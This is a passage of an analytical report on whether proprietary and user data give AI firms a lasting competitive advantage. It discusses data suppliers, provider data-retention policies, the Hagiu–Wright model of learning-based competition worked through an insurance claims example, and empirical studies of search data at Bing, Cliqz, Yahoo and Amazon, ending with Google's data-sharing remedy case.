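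The supply of experts for hire is large and growing. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to its chief executive's announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody 2026). Foody wants to sell the same services to ordinary companies, and says that labs and businesses draw on the same network of experts. *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk published by the investor Sequoia Capital, names Harvey and the customer service company Sierra among Mercor's customers. A competitor of Harvey's could hire lawyers through Mercor too. Even if a contract keeps the finished examples exclusive, it can't easily stop the experts from doing similar work for someone else.

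Suppliers also sell environments, which are working copies of software where an AI agent practises a job and a program checks the result. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 such suppliers and reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, and at that price 200 would cost around $4 million. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the industry and concluded that good tasks and environments had become a key bottleneck in improving models. Plato, a recent entrant, raised $16 million to build simulated jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

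Some of these products contain records that outsiders could not normally see. Halluminate sells environments for finance. Finance professionals wrote and reviewed its test of 88 problems on company acquisitions, which uses anonymised data from real private deals. Confidential records are therefore sometimes for sale, but an insurer might not sell its fraud files to a competitor's supplier.

An agent could learn to find the right form and check the policy limit in a simulated claims office, but it would learn that real adjusters stop reading after the second paragraph only if the simulation's designers already knew this and built it in.

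### What model providers can learn from customers

A company can also lose exclusive control of its data through its own suppliers. When the claims sorter runs on a rented model, each request may send the provider a claim file and the insurer's instructions for handling it. An agent that works inside the insurer's systems leaves a longer record, including which documents it opened and where an employee corrected it. Providers also send engineers to work with large customers. An engineer who spends three months building a claims system learns how the insurer makes decisions, even without taking any files.

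The experiments on new knowledge found that facts that appear only once are hard for a model to learn. But an insurer's prompts repeat the same rules thousands of times with different claims, which is roughly the repetition training needs. If a provider trained on those prompts, every other insurer could benefit.

In July 2026, Satya Nadella of Microsoft warned that customers "essentially pay for intelligence twice", once in money and once in the knowledge they reveal, and Alex Karp of Palantir gave a similar warning (Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). Both are chief executives of companies that want to sell to the same customers. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train their models on enterprise data, but security experts told Forlini that providers might still learn how customers work in less direct ways.

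Chavez (2026) makes the strongest version of the accusation in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, arguing that a provider's staff learn from a customer even if the model doesn't, and that OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated data to improve its products. OpenAI has published a study of 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, sorted by task and job title and matched with the companies' financial results. OpenAI could use such a study to decide which products to build next, but the study doesn't show that one insurer's rules reached another insurer.

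Chavez, who runs a privacy software company, takes his main example from work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent most of a year on the problem, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI heard rumours of a breakthrough, put about 10,000 agents on the problem, and announced a solution the day after Buckmaster posted his results. It first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped improve its models. Two days later it ruled this out, citing an internal review of Buckmaster's prompts. Chavez replies that the rumour was enough. He may be right, but no data policy would have kept OpenAI from hearing the rumour, and a competitor could have heard it too.

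A provider can promise not to train on customers' data and still store it for other purposes. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in, according to 新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026). Under zero data retention, the provider also deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request, so there is nothing left to train on, leak or hand over. *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that OpenAI offers this to eligible API customers, including for its most advanced models.

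In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its most powerful models for 30 days, saying it needed them to detect attacks that show up only across many requests. After customers objected, it said in August that the data could stay in the customer's own cloud. OpenAI's alternative is an automated system that looks for misuse across requests and shows staff only the type of activity, not the text. An analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) points out that a system can't detect patterns over time unless it retains some information.

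A customer has to trust the provider to follow these terms, because it can't inspect the provider's servers. It could instead run a model with public weights on its own machines, but that takes more technical work and often means using a weaker model. The terms also don't cover what a visiting engineer remembers. Confidentiality agreements do, but they protect documents better than they protect a general sense of what makes a claims system succeed.

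### Limits on pooling customers' data

A company that sells claims-sorting software to 50 insurers may hold 200,000 of their files and still have no right to train one model on all of them. Business contracts often allow a supplier to use the customer's data only to provide the service. An insurer has good reason to insist on this, because a model trained on pooled files would let its competitors benefit from its experience.

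Privacy law further limits how suppliers can use their customers' data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer must follow the customer's documented instructions. If it uses the data for its own purposes, it takes on the legal responsibilities of the data's owner and needs its own legal grounds, which are harder to find for health records. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA allows suppliers that handle patient records for hospitals and health insurers to use those records only as their contracts permit.

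Anonymous data is exempt from the European rules, but claim files are hard to make anonymous. If a file describes a 34-year-old concrete finisher who fell onto exposed rebar after a vibrator malfunctioned, his colleagues could recognise him even with his name removed. Removing those details too would protect him, but might remove what made the file useful for training.

Pooling the insurers' files would help more with rare claims than with routine ones. If each of the 50 insurers has 4,000 files, a separate model for each could do nearly as well as a pooled one on routine claims, because most of the curves that Je and Raffel measured had levelled off by 2,500 to 5,000 examples. But a type of fraud that occurs once in a thousand claims would appear about four times in each insurer's files and 200 times in the pool. The company would need permission from many insurers to learn from those 200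 cases, and so would a competitor with the same model and adjusters.

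## Economic models of advantage from user data

Suppose a company gets permission to pool the files of all 50 insurers it serves, and no competitor can obtain similar data. The pooled data protects the company from competition only if more claims keep improving its claims sorter and insurers pay for the improvement. In an economic model of this kind of competition, the size of a company's data lead can matter less than how long a competitor would take to catch up.

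### Investors' arguments

In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Casado and Lauten (2019) argued that data rarely holds off competitors for long. A factory's cost per unit falls as the factory grows, but they argued that each useful new example of data tends to cost more than the last, because common cases turn up first and the rest are harder to find and label. Each new example also tends to add less, because it overlaps with earlier ones or matters to only a few customers. Meanwhile, older data goes stale, and a larger collection takes more work to keep current.

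The cost of finding each new type of rare claim can rise quickly. Suppose there are 200 rare types, each occurring on average once in a thousand files, and labelling a file costs $25. The first 1,000 files will contain about 126 types, at roughly $200 per type. The next 1,000 will add about 46 new types at $540 each, and the 1,000 after that only 17, at $1,460 each.

Casado and Lauten's main evidence is a study of questions that customers sent to a support chatbot. The first 20% of the effort covered about 20% of what customers wanted, and coverage levelled off near 40%, partly because customers worded many questions in ways that nobody repeated. That limit applied to the chatbots of 2019, but a current foundation model can usually recognise an oddly worded question about a late parcel without having seen one like it. Their example is therefore out of date, but the change supports their conclusion,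 because every competitor can pay to use the same models.

They acknowledged that data can protect a company when the sources of that data are scarce or won't deal with more than one supplier, and named Equifax, LexisNexis and Experian as companies that have dominated their markets for decades. A small gain in accuracy might also win most of the customers, as with a cancer test that is right 85% of the time instead of 80%, though they had seen few such cases.

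Other investors expect more protection from the data customers produce by using a product. Greylock's *Vertical AI* (2023) describes a startup's initial data as a preliminary moat and the data from customers' use as the long-term one. This usage data might include labels that customers add to their own records. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *Moats in ML*, also expected usage to be the lasting moat, because more queries show developers where a system fails.

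Usage data is inexpensive to collect because customers create it as they work. It also stays current, since this year's corrections reflect this year's treatments and prices. But the ten-thousandth correction of the same mistake improves the model very little. And if only recent data is useful, a competitor that wins those customers will soon have the useful data too.

In *The New Moats* (2017), Jerry Chen of Greylock predicted that startups could build moats with AI. In his 2023 revision, he wrote that user data and feedback deepen a data moat over time, but he still concluded that "the new moats are the old moats", such as brand, scale and a place in the customer's workflow.

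Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has become more enthusiastic about proprietary data. Its newsletter *Blueprints for data infrastructure lakehouse storage data is not the new oil* (2020) called data "not a magical moat". In *Fruits of the Walled Garden*, Andrusko and Rampell (2025) advised startups to build on restricted, valuable data because OpenAI and Anthropic had begun selling finished applications in competition with their own customers. Their examples are vLex, which spent years collecting and digitising Spanish legal material, and OpenEvidence, which licensed medical research. a16z's *The AI Opportunity That Goes Beyond Models* (January 2026) listed applications built on proprietary data as one of the firm's three main investment themes.

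The firm's emphasis has changed more than its reasoning, because vLex and OpenEvidence both fit the exceptions that Casado and Lauten allowed. But Andrusko and Rampell go further by calling a successful collection "nearly impossible to replicate" and saying that OpenEvidence gives users a far better experience than general models. In tests by Vishwanath and colleagues, however, general models gave better answers than OpenEvidence, so a competitor may not need to replicate the collection.

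All these investors have money at stake. Greylock's essay promotes two companies it has invested in, Responsiv and Notable Health, and Andrusko and Rampell end by inviting founders with similar plans to get in touch. Founders also know what investors want to hear. In *Moats are for castles* (2026), the investment firm SignalFire complains that every pitch includes the same slide citing proprietary data as a defense, and that startups rarely have a real moat so early. None of these essays compares how companies with a lot of data and companies with little have fared.

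Mandal and Sinha ranked five kinds of moat in *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape*, a June 2026 paper on Stanford Law School's website. From weakest to strongest, the moats are workflows, specialised tools and integrations, compliance, a "Brain" that combines public and private data, and the embedded judgement of experts. Mandal and Sinha compare the progress of foundation models to a rising sea that washes away the weaker moats.

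The evidence is weaker for the moats they rank higher. Their example for compliance is Jump, a note-taking tool that about one in ten US financial advisers reportedly use, and for the "Brain" it is Accordance, a tax and accounting startup with about 50 teams as customers. They name no company for embedded judgement, the moat they rank strongest. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

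Mandal and Sinha also claim that every additional customer and observed decision widens the lead of a product with embedded judgement, but the lead can't keep widening once the product has little left to learn. They add that a customer's accumulated history makes switching harder, which is an effect of within-user learning. The economists model the two advantages separately.

### What a product is worth with user data

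Hagiu and Wright model an incumbent and an entrant that compete for the same customers year after year. They circulated the model in 2020, and Hagiu and Wright published a version in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2023. A customer values each product at

value = *s* + *f*(*N*)

where *s* is what the product is worth without user data, and *N* is the amount of data the company has gathered from past customers. The learning function *f* gives the extra value from that data. It never falls as *N* grows, and in the basic model it eventually levels off.

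The function measures what customers would pay, so it can have a different shape from a data efficiency curve. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance software, which may reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data and need far more to reach 99.99%. The last few points are worth the most because they make the software safe enough to rely on. A smart thermostat, by contrast, learns a household's habits quickly and then has little left to learn, which helps explain why Nest, the first company to sell one, now has strong competitors.

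Both companies in the model have the same running cost and set their prices each year. Customers are all alike, so whichever company offers the most value after subtracting the price wins every customer that year. Once both have learned all they can, the entrant wins if

*s*<sub>E</sub> + max *f*<sub>E</sub> ≥ *s*<sub>I</sub> + max *f*<sub>I</sub>

where E is the entrant and I is the incumbent. If data can add the same maximum value to both products, the better underlying product wins, even if the incumbent has ten times as much data.

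### How an entrant with less data can win

The entrant has to survive until it has learned enough. Suppose the incumbent's claims sorter is worth $5 per claim without user data, and user data adds another $5. The entrant's sorter has no user data yet, but its better interface makes it worth $6 per claim. Each sorter costs $4 per claim to run.

If the incumbent sells at cost, insurers get $10 of value for $4, a benefit of $6. The entrant's sorter is worth only $6 to them, so the entrant can match that benefit only by giving the sorter away, at a loss of $4 per claim. It accepts the loss because customers provide data that improves the sorter. Once the data adds the full $5 of value, the sorter is worth $11, and the entrant can permanently charge $1 above cost.

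Whether this pays depends on how long the learning takes. The amounts in the table are for an insurer with one claim a year, assuming that the entrant's data adds nothing until the learning is complete and that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

| Years the entrant needs to learn | Losses, in today's money | Later profits, in today's money | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $9.00 | Entrant |
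| 2 | $7.60 | $8.10 | Entrant |
| 3 | $10.84 | $7.29 | Incumbent |

For the general case, Hagiu and Wright work backwards from the point where both companies have finished learning. At each earlier stage, a company is willing to lose as much on price as winning that year's customers would add to its future profits. The entrant wins if *s*<sub>E</sub> − *s*<sub>I</sub> is at least Δ, where

Δ = (1 − δ) · Σ δ<sup>*j*</sup> [*f*<sub>I</sub>(*N*<sub>I</sub> + *j*) − *f*<sub>E</sub>(*N*<sub>E</sub> + *j*)]

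δ is the value today of a dollar next year, and the sum runs over all years *j*, starting with the current year, *j* = 0. Δ is a weighted average, with earlier years counting more, of the gap between what the incumbent's data would add and what the entrant's would add if each company served all customers from now on. In the example, Δ is $0.50 if the entrant needs one year to learn, $0.95 if it needs two and $1.36 if it needs three. The entrant's better interface is worth $1, which outweighs the incumbent's data advantage in the first two cases.

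The incumbent's lead in data value is $5 in all three cases, but the outcome depends on how long the entrant takes to learn. If a new fine-tuning method cuts the number of examples needed, the entrant may be able to afford to compete even though its first product is just as far behind.

An entrant limits what the incumbent can charge even when it fails to win the customers. If learning takes three years, the incumbent could charge $8 per claim against a competitor that never sold below cost. But the entrant is willing to price 45 cents below cost, because one year with the customers would leave it with only two more years of learning, and from there it could win. The incumbent therefore has to lower its price to $7.55.

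Under these assumptions, Hagiu and Wright prove that the company that would create the most total value over time wins, regardless of who starts with more data. This result depends on companies being able to compete on price. If every product had to be free, customers would compare only today's products, and the entrant could not make up for a worse one by charging less. An entrant also can't easily charge less than zero. If the sorter cost only $2 to run, the entrant in the example would have to pay insurers $2 per claim to use it.

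In the model, the entrant also has other advantages that it may not have in practice. The entrant can borrow without limit, and everyone knows in advance how fast each company will learn. A real startup has to persuade investors to cover three years of losses based on a guess about how fast it will learn. But real insurers differ, so an entrant could start with the few that care most about its interface instead of subsidising the whole market.

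### Across-user and within-user learning

The example so far involves across-user learning, because one insurer's corrections improve the sorter for every insurer. A supplier whose contracts forbid pooling customer data can improve each customer's sorter only with that customer's own files.

Within-user learning creates a switching cost. Suppose two suppliers' sorters are each worth $5 to a new customer, and three years of an insurer's own records make its current sorter worth $3 more to it. The other supplier then has to charge at least $3 less to win the insurer's business.

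Hagiu and Wright find that the winner generally earns more from across-user learning than from within-user learning, even though within-user learning locks customers in. In the example with three years of learning, the incumbent earns $3.55 per claim every year, which has a present value of $35.50. If all the learning were within-user, its total profit would be $3.55.

The difference comes from how much a single insurer can improve the entrant's sorter by switching to it. With across-user learning, one insurer can't improve it much, so it compares today's products and pays heavily for the better one. With within-user learning, an insurer that stays with the entrant for three years will have a sorter worth $11. The incumbent can then charge only for the small difference in long-term value between the two sorters, which in practice might mean a large discount for signing up. If insurers consider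 only the current year instead of planning ahead, the two kinds of learning are equally profitable.

A supplier that learns from both pooled data and each customer's own data has the strongest position, because pooled data helps it win new customers and their own data helps it keep them. In the lecture slides *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) applies this to language models. A version of ChatGPT customised for one company may improve as the company's employees use it, without passing what it learns to the general model. This within-user learning could make it harder for the company to switch to Anthropic's Claude. Hagiu asks whether the law should let a customer take its activity logs to a competitor, since the logs contain the provider's data as well as the customer's.

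He also points out that companies don't always learn much from people using their products. Google can see which search result a person clicks, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Insurance claims have the same problem, because an adjuster's correction arrives within minutes but the outcome of the claim may take longer. Chatbot makers have tried to learn more from each conversation by letting users rate an answer or choose between two.

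A lot of data from another product may not help either. Hagiu and Wright cite x.ai, a startup (unrelated to Elon Musk's company) whose software agent arranged meetings by email. Google had an enormous number of emails and calendars, but x.ai's founder said it had no examples of people negotiating a time with a software agent, which x.ai needed.

### When customers' expectations matter

People often use "network effect" to describe a cycle in which more users generate more data, which improves the product. In an ordinary network effect, customers care directly about who else uses a product, as they do with a telephone or a messaging app. An insurer buying software to sort claims cares only whether it works, not whether other insurers use it. If the insurer can switch freely next year, it can judge today's product and ignore what other insurers are likely to do.

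Hagiu and Wright identify three situations in which it can't ignore them:

- The product improves during the period the customer has paid for, as cloud software does.
- Customers pay once and use the product for years.
- The product learns both across users and within users, so leaving means giving up what it has learned about the customer.

In each case, an insurer wants to choose the supplier that other insurers will choose, because that supplier's product will improve the most. If insurers expect each other to stay with the incumbent, they may all stay, even if they would all be better off with the entrant.

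Suppose two new suppliers offer insurers free products. Data pooled across insurers can add $2 of value per claim, and an insurer's own data adds $3 after a year. If insurers expect one another to choose the better-known supplier, the lesser-known one can be sure of winning only if its product is at least $1.80 better. Any lead is enough if insurers instead expect one another to choose the better product. If the products learn from only pooled data or only each insurer's own data, these expectations no longer matter and the $1.80 requirement disappears.

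Customers may not anticipate how a product will improve as other people use it. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, argue that people are less likely to notice such improvement than to notice that their friends have joined a social network. They give other reasons why network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects. A company can buy data more easily than it can buy customers, and a few large hospitals or law firms may supply enough of it. To stay ahead, the company must also keep cleaning the data and improving its algorithms, whereas a classified advertising site such as Craigslist can keep its lead with little new work because buyers go where the sellers are.

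### Why forced data sharing can reduce competition

If data keeps entrants out, a government could make the incumbent share it. Once the entrant has the data, it competes harder, and customers benefit. But Hagiu and Wright show that competition can weaken before the data is shared, because an entrant that expects to get it soon for free has less reason to lose money collecting its own.

In the claims-sorting example, suppose the entrant needs three years to learn and its underlying product is $2 better than the incumbent's. Without data sharing, the entrant wins immediately by selling below cost, and insurers get a benefit of $6 per claim. If everyone knows that the incumbent must hand over its data after one year, the entrant waits, the incumbent raises its price to $7, and the insurers' benefit falls to $3 for that year. They gain nothing later, because the entrant would have won anyway.

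If the entrant's product is only $1 better, it never wins without sharing, and the insurers' benefit stays at $2.45. With sharing, their benefit is $2 in the first year and $6 each year after that. So sharing helps customers when the entrant is too far behind to catch up without it, but can hurt them when the entrant would have caught up anyway.

Privacy rules can also favor incumbents. A rule that slows learning for everyone delays an entrant but has little effect on an incumbent that has already learned what it needs. These results are a reason to look closely at each market before intervening. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) argues more broadly against intervention, on the grounds that data alone is not a sound basis for sweeping regulation of generative AI. The model doesn't support so broad a position, because in some of its cases sharing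 data leaves customers much better off.

### How a better foundation model changes the lead

Now suppose both companies build on the same foundation model and a much better one comes out. With the old model, each claims sorter is worth $5 without user data, and data can add at most $5. The new model can already do most of what the old one had to learn from the data, so each sorter is worth $9 without data, and data can add at most $1. The fully trained incumbent's lead over a new entrant falls from $5 to $1, although it has lost no data and its product is still worth $10.

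In speech recognition, people used to train software such as Nuance's Dragon to recognise their own voices, and it got better the longer they used it. Later systems, trained on existing databases of speech, understood new speakers with little or no training from them. Hagiu and Wright report that many more companies could then offer speech products.

A better model could also leave the value of the data unchanged or increase it. For example, an older model may have learned little from a closed claim beyond its severity rating, while a newer one might process the whole file, connect it with others, and detect that one clinic's patients keep needing second operations. Mandal and Sinha expect recent models to find patterns in private data that companies couldn't identify before.

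The table compares these possibilities. Its last column, Δ, is how much better the entrant's underlying product must be for the entrant to win if it again needs three years to learn.

| Effect of the new model | Value without data | Most that data can add | Incumbent's lead over a new entrant | Edge the entrant needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | $5 | $5 | $5 | $1.36 |
| Replaces most of the data | $9 | $1 | $1 | $0.27 |
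| Leaves the value of data unchanged | $9 | $5 | $5 | $1.36 |
| Makes data more useful | $9 | $8 | $8 | $2.17 |

The last row agrees with a general result in the model. Suppose each additional year of data becomes more valuable by the same amount for both companies. The incumbent's advantage then grows, provided that the incumbent is closer than the entrant to the end of its learning and its data keeps adding value for at least as long as the entrant's.

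A better model might also shorten the time it takes to learn from data. If data could add $8 but the entrant needed only one year to collect enough, the entrant would need an edge of just $0.80. It would find it easier to win than before the new model, even though the incumbent's initial lead would be larger. But faster learning can instead help the incumbent. If neither company has enough data for it to be useful yet, and both suddenly need less, the incumbent reaches the useful stage sooner and its advantage grows.

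The fine-tuning experiments don't settle which row is most realistic, because they measure loss or accuracy, not what customers would pay. Some results fit the second row. In Zhang and colleagues' translation experiments, for example, doubling the data removed the same share of the remaining loss in larger models as in smaller ones, but larger models had less loss remaining. Other results suggest that better models gain more from an archive. Han, Kim and colleagues found that larger models needed much less rewritten text to learn the contents of a set of documents.

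Both effects could occur in the same product. A new model might sort routine claims so well that 200,000 old claims add almost nothing, and also be the first model that can use the 200 fraud cases among them.

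## Measurements of what user data is worth

Researchers have measured, mostly in web search, how much user data improves a product and how people respond to the improvement. A search engine records what each person types and which result they click, and it can use these records to rank results for the next person who types the same thing. Google handles about 90% of the world's searches. Antitrust authorities attribute part of that share to Google's larger store of records, while the company argues that extra data soon stops helping much.

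### Paying people to use Bing

For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment to find out why so few Americans use Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 people who searched on a desktop or laptop and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. The results cover the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. Nearly all used Google at the start, and the researchers randomly assigned these users to four groups.

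| Group | What the researchers did | What the Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed them how to change their bookmarks | Kept using Google |
| Active choice | Made them choose a default search engine | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those still used Bing after two months |
| Switch bonus | Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made them choose | Bing's share rose to 31%, 64% or 74%, and a third of those who switched for $10 kept it |

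Few people left Google when the researchers walked them through switching, so the nuisance of switching wasn't the only reason they stayed. Far more chose Bing after using it for two weeks, and 66% of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected. Inertia also mattered, since 42% of those in the default change group who still used Bing had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

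The extension also tested how much people care about quality. For half of the Google users in the $10 bonus group, it reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on every page without their knowledge. These users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, within the margin of error. A fall of up to 9 points would also fit the data.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to fit a model of the share of people, *s*, who leave their browser's default search engine:

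*s* = (1 − φ) · *S*(*q* − *c*)

Here φ is the fraction of people who never think about the choice, *q* is how much better people believe the other search engine is, and *c* is the cost of switching. *S*(*x*) is the share of people whose personal preference for the default is weaker than *x*. The researchers estimated that 34% of people never think about the choice, that the cost of switching is almost zero, and that Google users underrate Bing.

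To simulate a market without these frictions, they set φ and *c* to zero and replaced *q* with the true difference in quality. In the simulation, Bing's share of US desktop searches rose from 11% to 24%. Google would still keep about three quarters of the market, so most people seem to prefer it.

### Adding Google's data to Bing's

Because the experiment did not change how much data Bing had, Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal logs to estimate the effect of more data. They sampled 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered in the previous year and followed each one for the next year. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which someone clicked the top result.

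That rate can change for reasons unrelated to data. People who search for a news event on the first day may click more often than those who return later to check a date. The researchers therefore counted only the changes that came from Bing putting a different result at the top. They fitted

click-through rate = α + β · (*n*<sup>1−θ</sup> − 1) / (1 − θ)

where *n* is the number of earlier searches for the term, α is 0.181, β is 0.0056 and θ is 0.946. When θ is close to 1, the curve is nearly logarithmic, so each doubling of *n* adds about the same amount. For terms with up to 5,000 searches, a doubling adds between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points.

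The curve implies that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, or one more click on the top result in every 77 searches. Allcott and colleagues put this improvement into their model of how people choose a search engine.

| Simulated change | Bing's share | Gain to users, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | $0 |
| Google shares its data | 11% | $0.01 |
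| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 12% | $0.07 |
| Users know how good both search engines are | 20% | $0.32 |
| No frictions | 24% | $5.92 |
| No frictions, and Google shares its data | 24% | $5.94 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 26% | $0.06 |
| Bing is the default on all browsers | 50% | −$72.91 |

Sharing data barely changes Bing's market share because it improves Bing's search results only a little and people hardly respond to better results. Google users who never open Bing also don't find out that it has improved.

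Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the experiment because it requires strong assumptions. It assumes that data affects clicks only through the results Bing shows and their order, extrapolates from new search terms to established ones, and leaves out any response from Google. The estimate of how people respond to quality has a wide margin of error, but even the strongest response consistent with the experiment leaves data sharing far less important than the other frictions. Microsoft supplied the logs, three of the researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has consulted for Google in litigation.

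### Rare searches

A smaller search engine might gain much more. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine that promised its users privacy. In April 2020, Cliqz produced results for the same 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of past user data, from 100% down to 0.1%, while keeping its algorithm and index of web pages fixed. This isolates the effect of data more cleanly than Bing's logs can.

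The researchers drew 1,000 queries from each of five groups, which they formed by ranking a week of German searches by popularity.

| Distinct queries | Average searches in the week | Share of all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% |

More than 500 online workers and two research assistants then rated the top five results for 493 of the queries, without knowing which search engine had produced them. For the three more popular groups, quality stopped rising once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For the two rarest groups, which make up 74% of searches, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. Google's results for rare queries were only slightly worse than its results for popular ones.

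The true effect of losing data is probably larger. Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm on the smaller datasets, and the researchers scaled down every click count in proportion, whereas a company with less data would also have noisier counts. But Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show that Cliqz, which closed shortly afterwards, would have caught up with Google if it had received more data.

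Much of the apparent conflict with the Bing estimate comes from the difference in size between Bing and Cliqz. On the curve that Allcott and colleagues fitted, a search engine that has received a search term 100 times is 1.8 percentage points behind one that has received it 1,000 times, while one that has received it only once is 4.7 points behind. Bing already has a substantial share of the market, so it has less to gain than Cliqz had.

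Whether a search term is rare also depends on the size of the search engine, because one with more users will receive the same term more often. In Bing's logs, about 39% of searches were for terms that people had entered fewer than 100 times in a year. This figure isn't directly comparable with Cliqz's 74% because the definitions differ.

The studies still differ on popular searches. Cliqz's ratings leveled off, but the Bing curve is logarithmic and never does. On the Bing curve, five times as much data would add only about one percentage point to the click-through rate, and human ratings of a couple of hundred popular queries could easily miss a difference that small. The curve also may not hold for well-established search terms, since it comes from new ones.

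Klein and colleagues conclude that data sharing is necessary for competition in search but probably not sufficient. As rough evidence that a better algorithm can't make up for less data, they point out that Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and built ChatGPT into Bing in 2023, yet Google's share stayed at about 90%. Allcott and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, that most Google users never tried the new Bing. If so, better data wouldn't have won them over either.

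### Personal histories and sales forecasts

The results in the Cliqz experiment were the same for everyone. Search engines can also learn from each person's history, and *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) found in Yahoo's search logs that learning from a person's own history and learning from other people's clicks reinforce each other. For example, some people who type "jaguar" want the car and others want the animal. Clicks from strangers show only that both are popular. If the search engine also knows that some of these people have been reading car reviews, it can work out which result suits which kind of person, and so learn more from each click.

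*Learning from Data and Network Effects* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2020), an earlier version of the work, concluded that a search engine with longer user histories may improve faster than an equally efficient rival with the same number of users. If so, counting only the people who have searched for a term would understate the larger company's advantage. A supplier of claims software might benefit similarly from knowing each insurer's past decisions, because it could tell whether an adjuster's correction reflected a general rule or one insurer's habit.

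This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because Yahoo did not randomly assign people longer histories. People with long histories may search for different things or be better at searching. The advantage might also come mostly from recent history. In its review of earlier research, *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports that click-through rates did not change when companies such as Yahoo and Microsoft cut the time they kept data about individuals to 90 days.

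Forecasting gives a similar warning against treating all data as interchangeable. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied Amazon's sales forecasts. In theory, the forecast error should shrink at the rate

1/√*N* + 1/√*T*

where *N* is the number of products and *T* is the number of time periods for which a product has been on sale. Quadrupling either number would halve its term. In practice, forecasts improved as Amazon gathered more periods of sales for a product, but having data on more products made almost no difference.

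Amazon's size therefore gave its forecasts less of an advantage than one might expect from its total data. A competitor that had sold the same product for just as long might forecast its sales about as well, even with a much smaller catalogue. Similarly, old back injury claims in an insurance archive might help sort new ones, while thousands of car claims might not help at all. But a foundation model may be better than Amazon's forecasting system at applying what it learns from one type of case to another, so the result for *N* may not hold for the claims sorter.

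### Taking away a leader's suggestions

Lei and colleagues measured what happened when a smaller company lost access to a market leader's data. They worked with a Chinese technology company whose app suggests ways to complete a search as the user types. The app ranked suggestions from the company's own records together with ones bought from the country's leading search engine. In a 108-day experiment that began in May 2021, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users to keep the combined list or see only the company's own suggestions. The ranking algorithm and the look of the app stayed the same.

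Without the leader's suggestions, users clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. They pressed the search button 5.7% more often, presumably because the suggestions had become less useful. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, so a 4.6% fall would reduce them by a little under 1%. As in the Bing experiment, people noticed that the product was worse but kept using it, and the number of searches did not change measurably.

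The loss fell from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% by the end. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, such as users getting used to worse suggestions, and concluded that the company was learning from its own data. The loss was smaller for terms that other users had already searched for often, which fits across-user learning, and for terms that the same user had searched for before, which fits within-user learning.

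The speed of this recovery may be the study's most useful number for an entrant. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a company with less data can win if it learns quickly enough, and here a company recovered about half of its loss in 16 weeks. But it learned from the roughly 1.2 million users who no longer saw the leader's suggestions, and few startups have that many users. The leader had also supplied finished suggestions selected by its own algorithm, so the company lost both the data and the selection, and the experiment can't separate the value of the two.

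### The order to share Google's search data

In August 2024 US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors certain data from its search index and from users' interactions with its results, partly on the theory that rivals need this data to compete.

Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government and its allies asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but reverse the decision on payments, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly ruling, arguing in a filing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If the court agrees, it would probably overturn the order to share data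 too.

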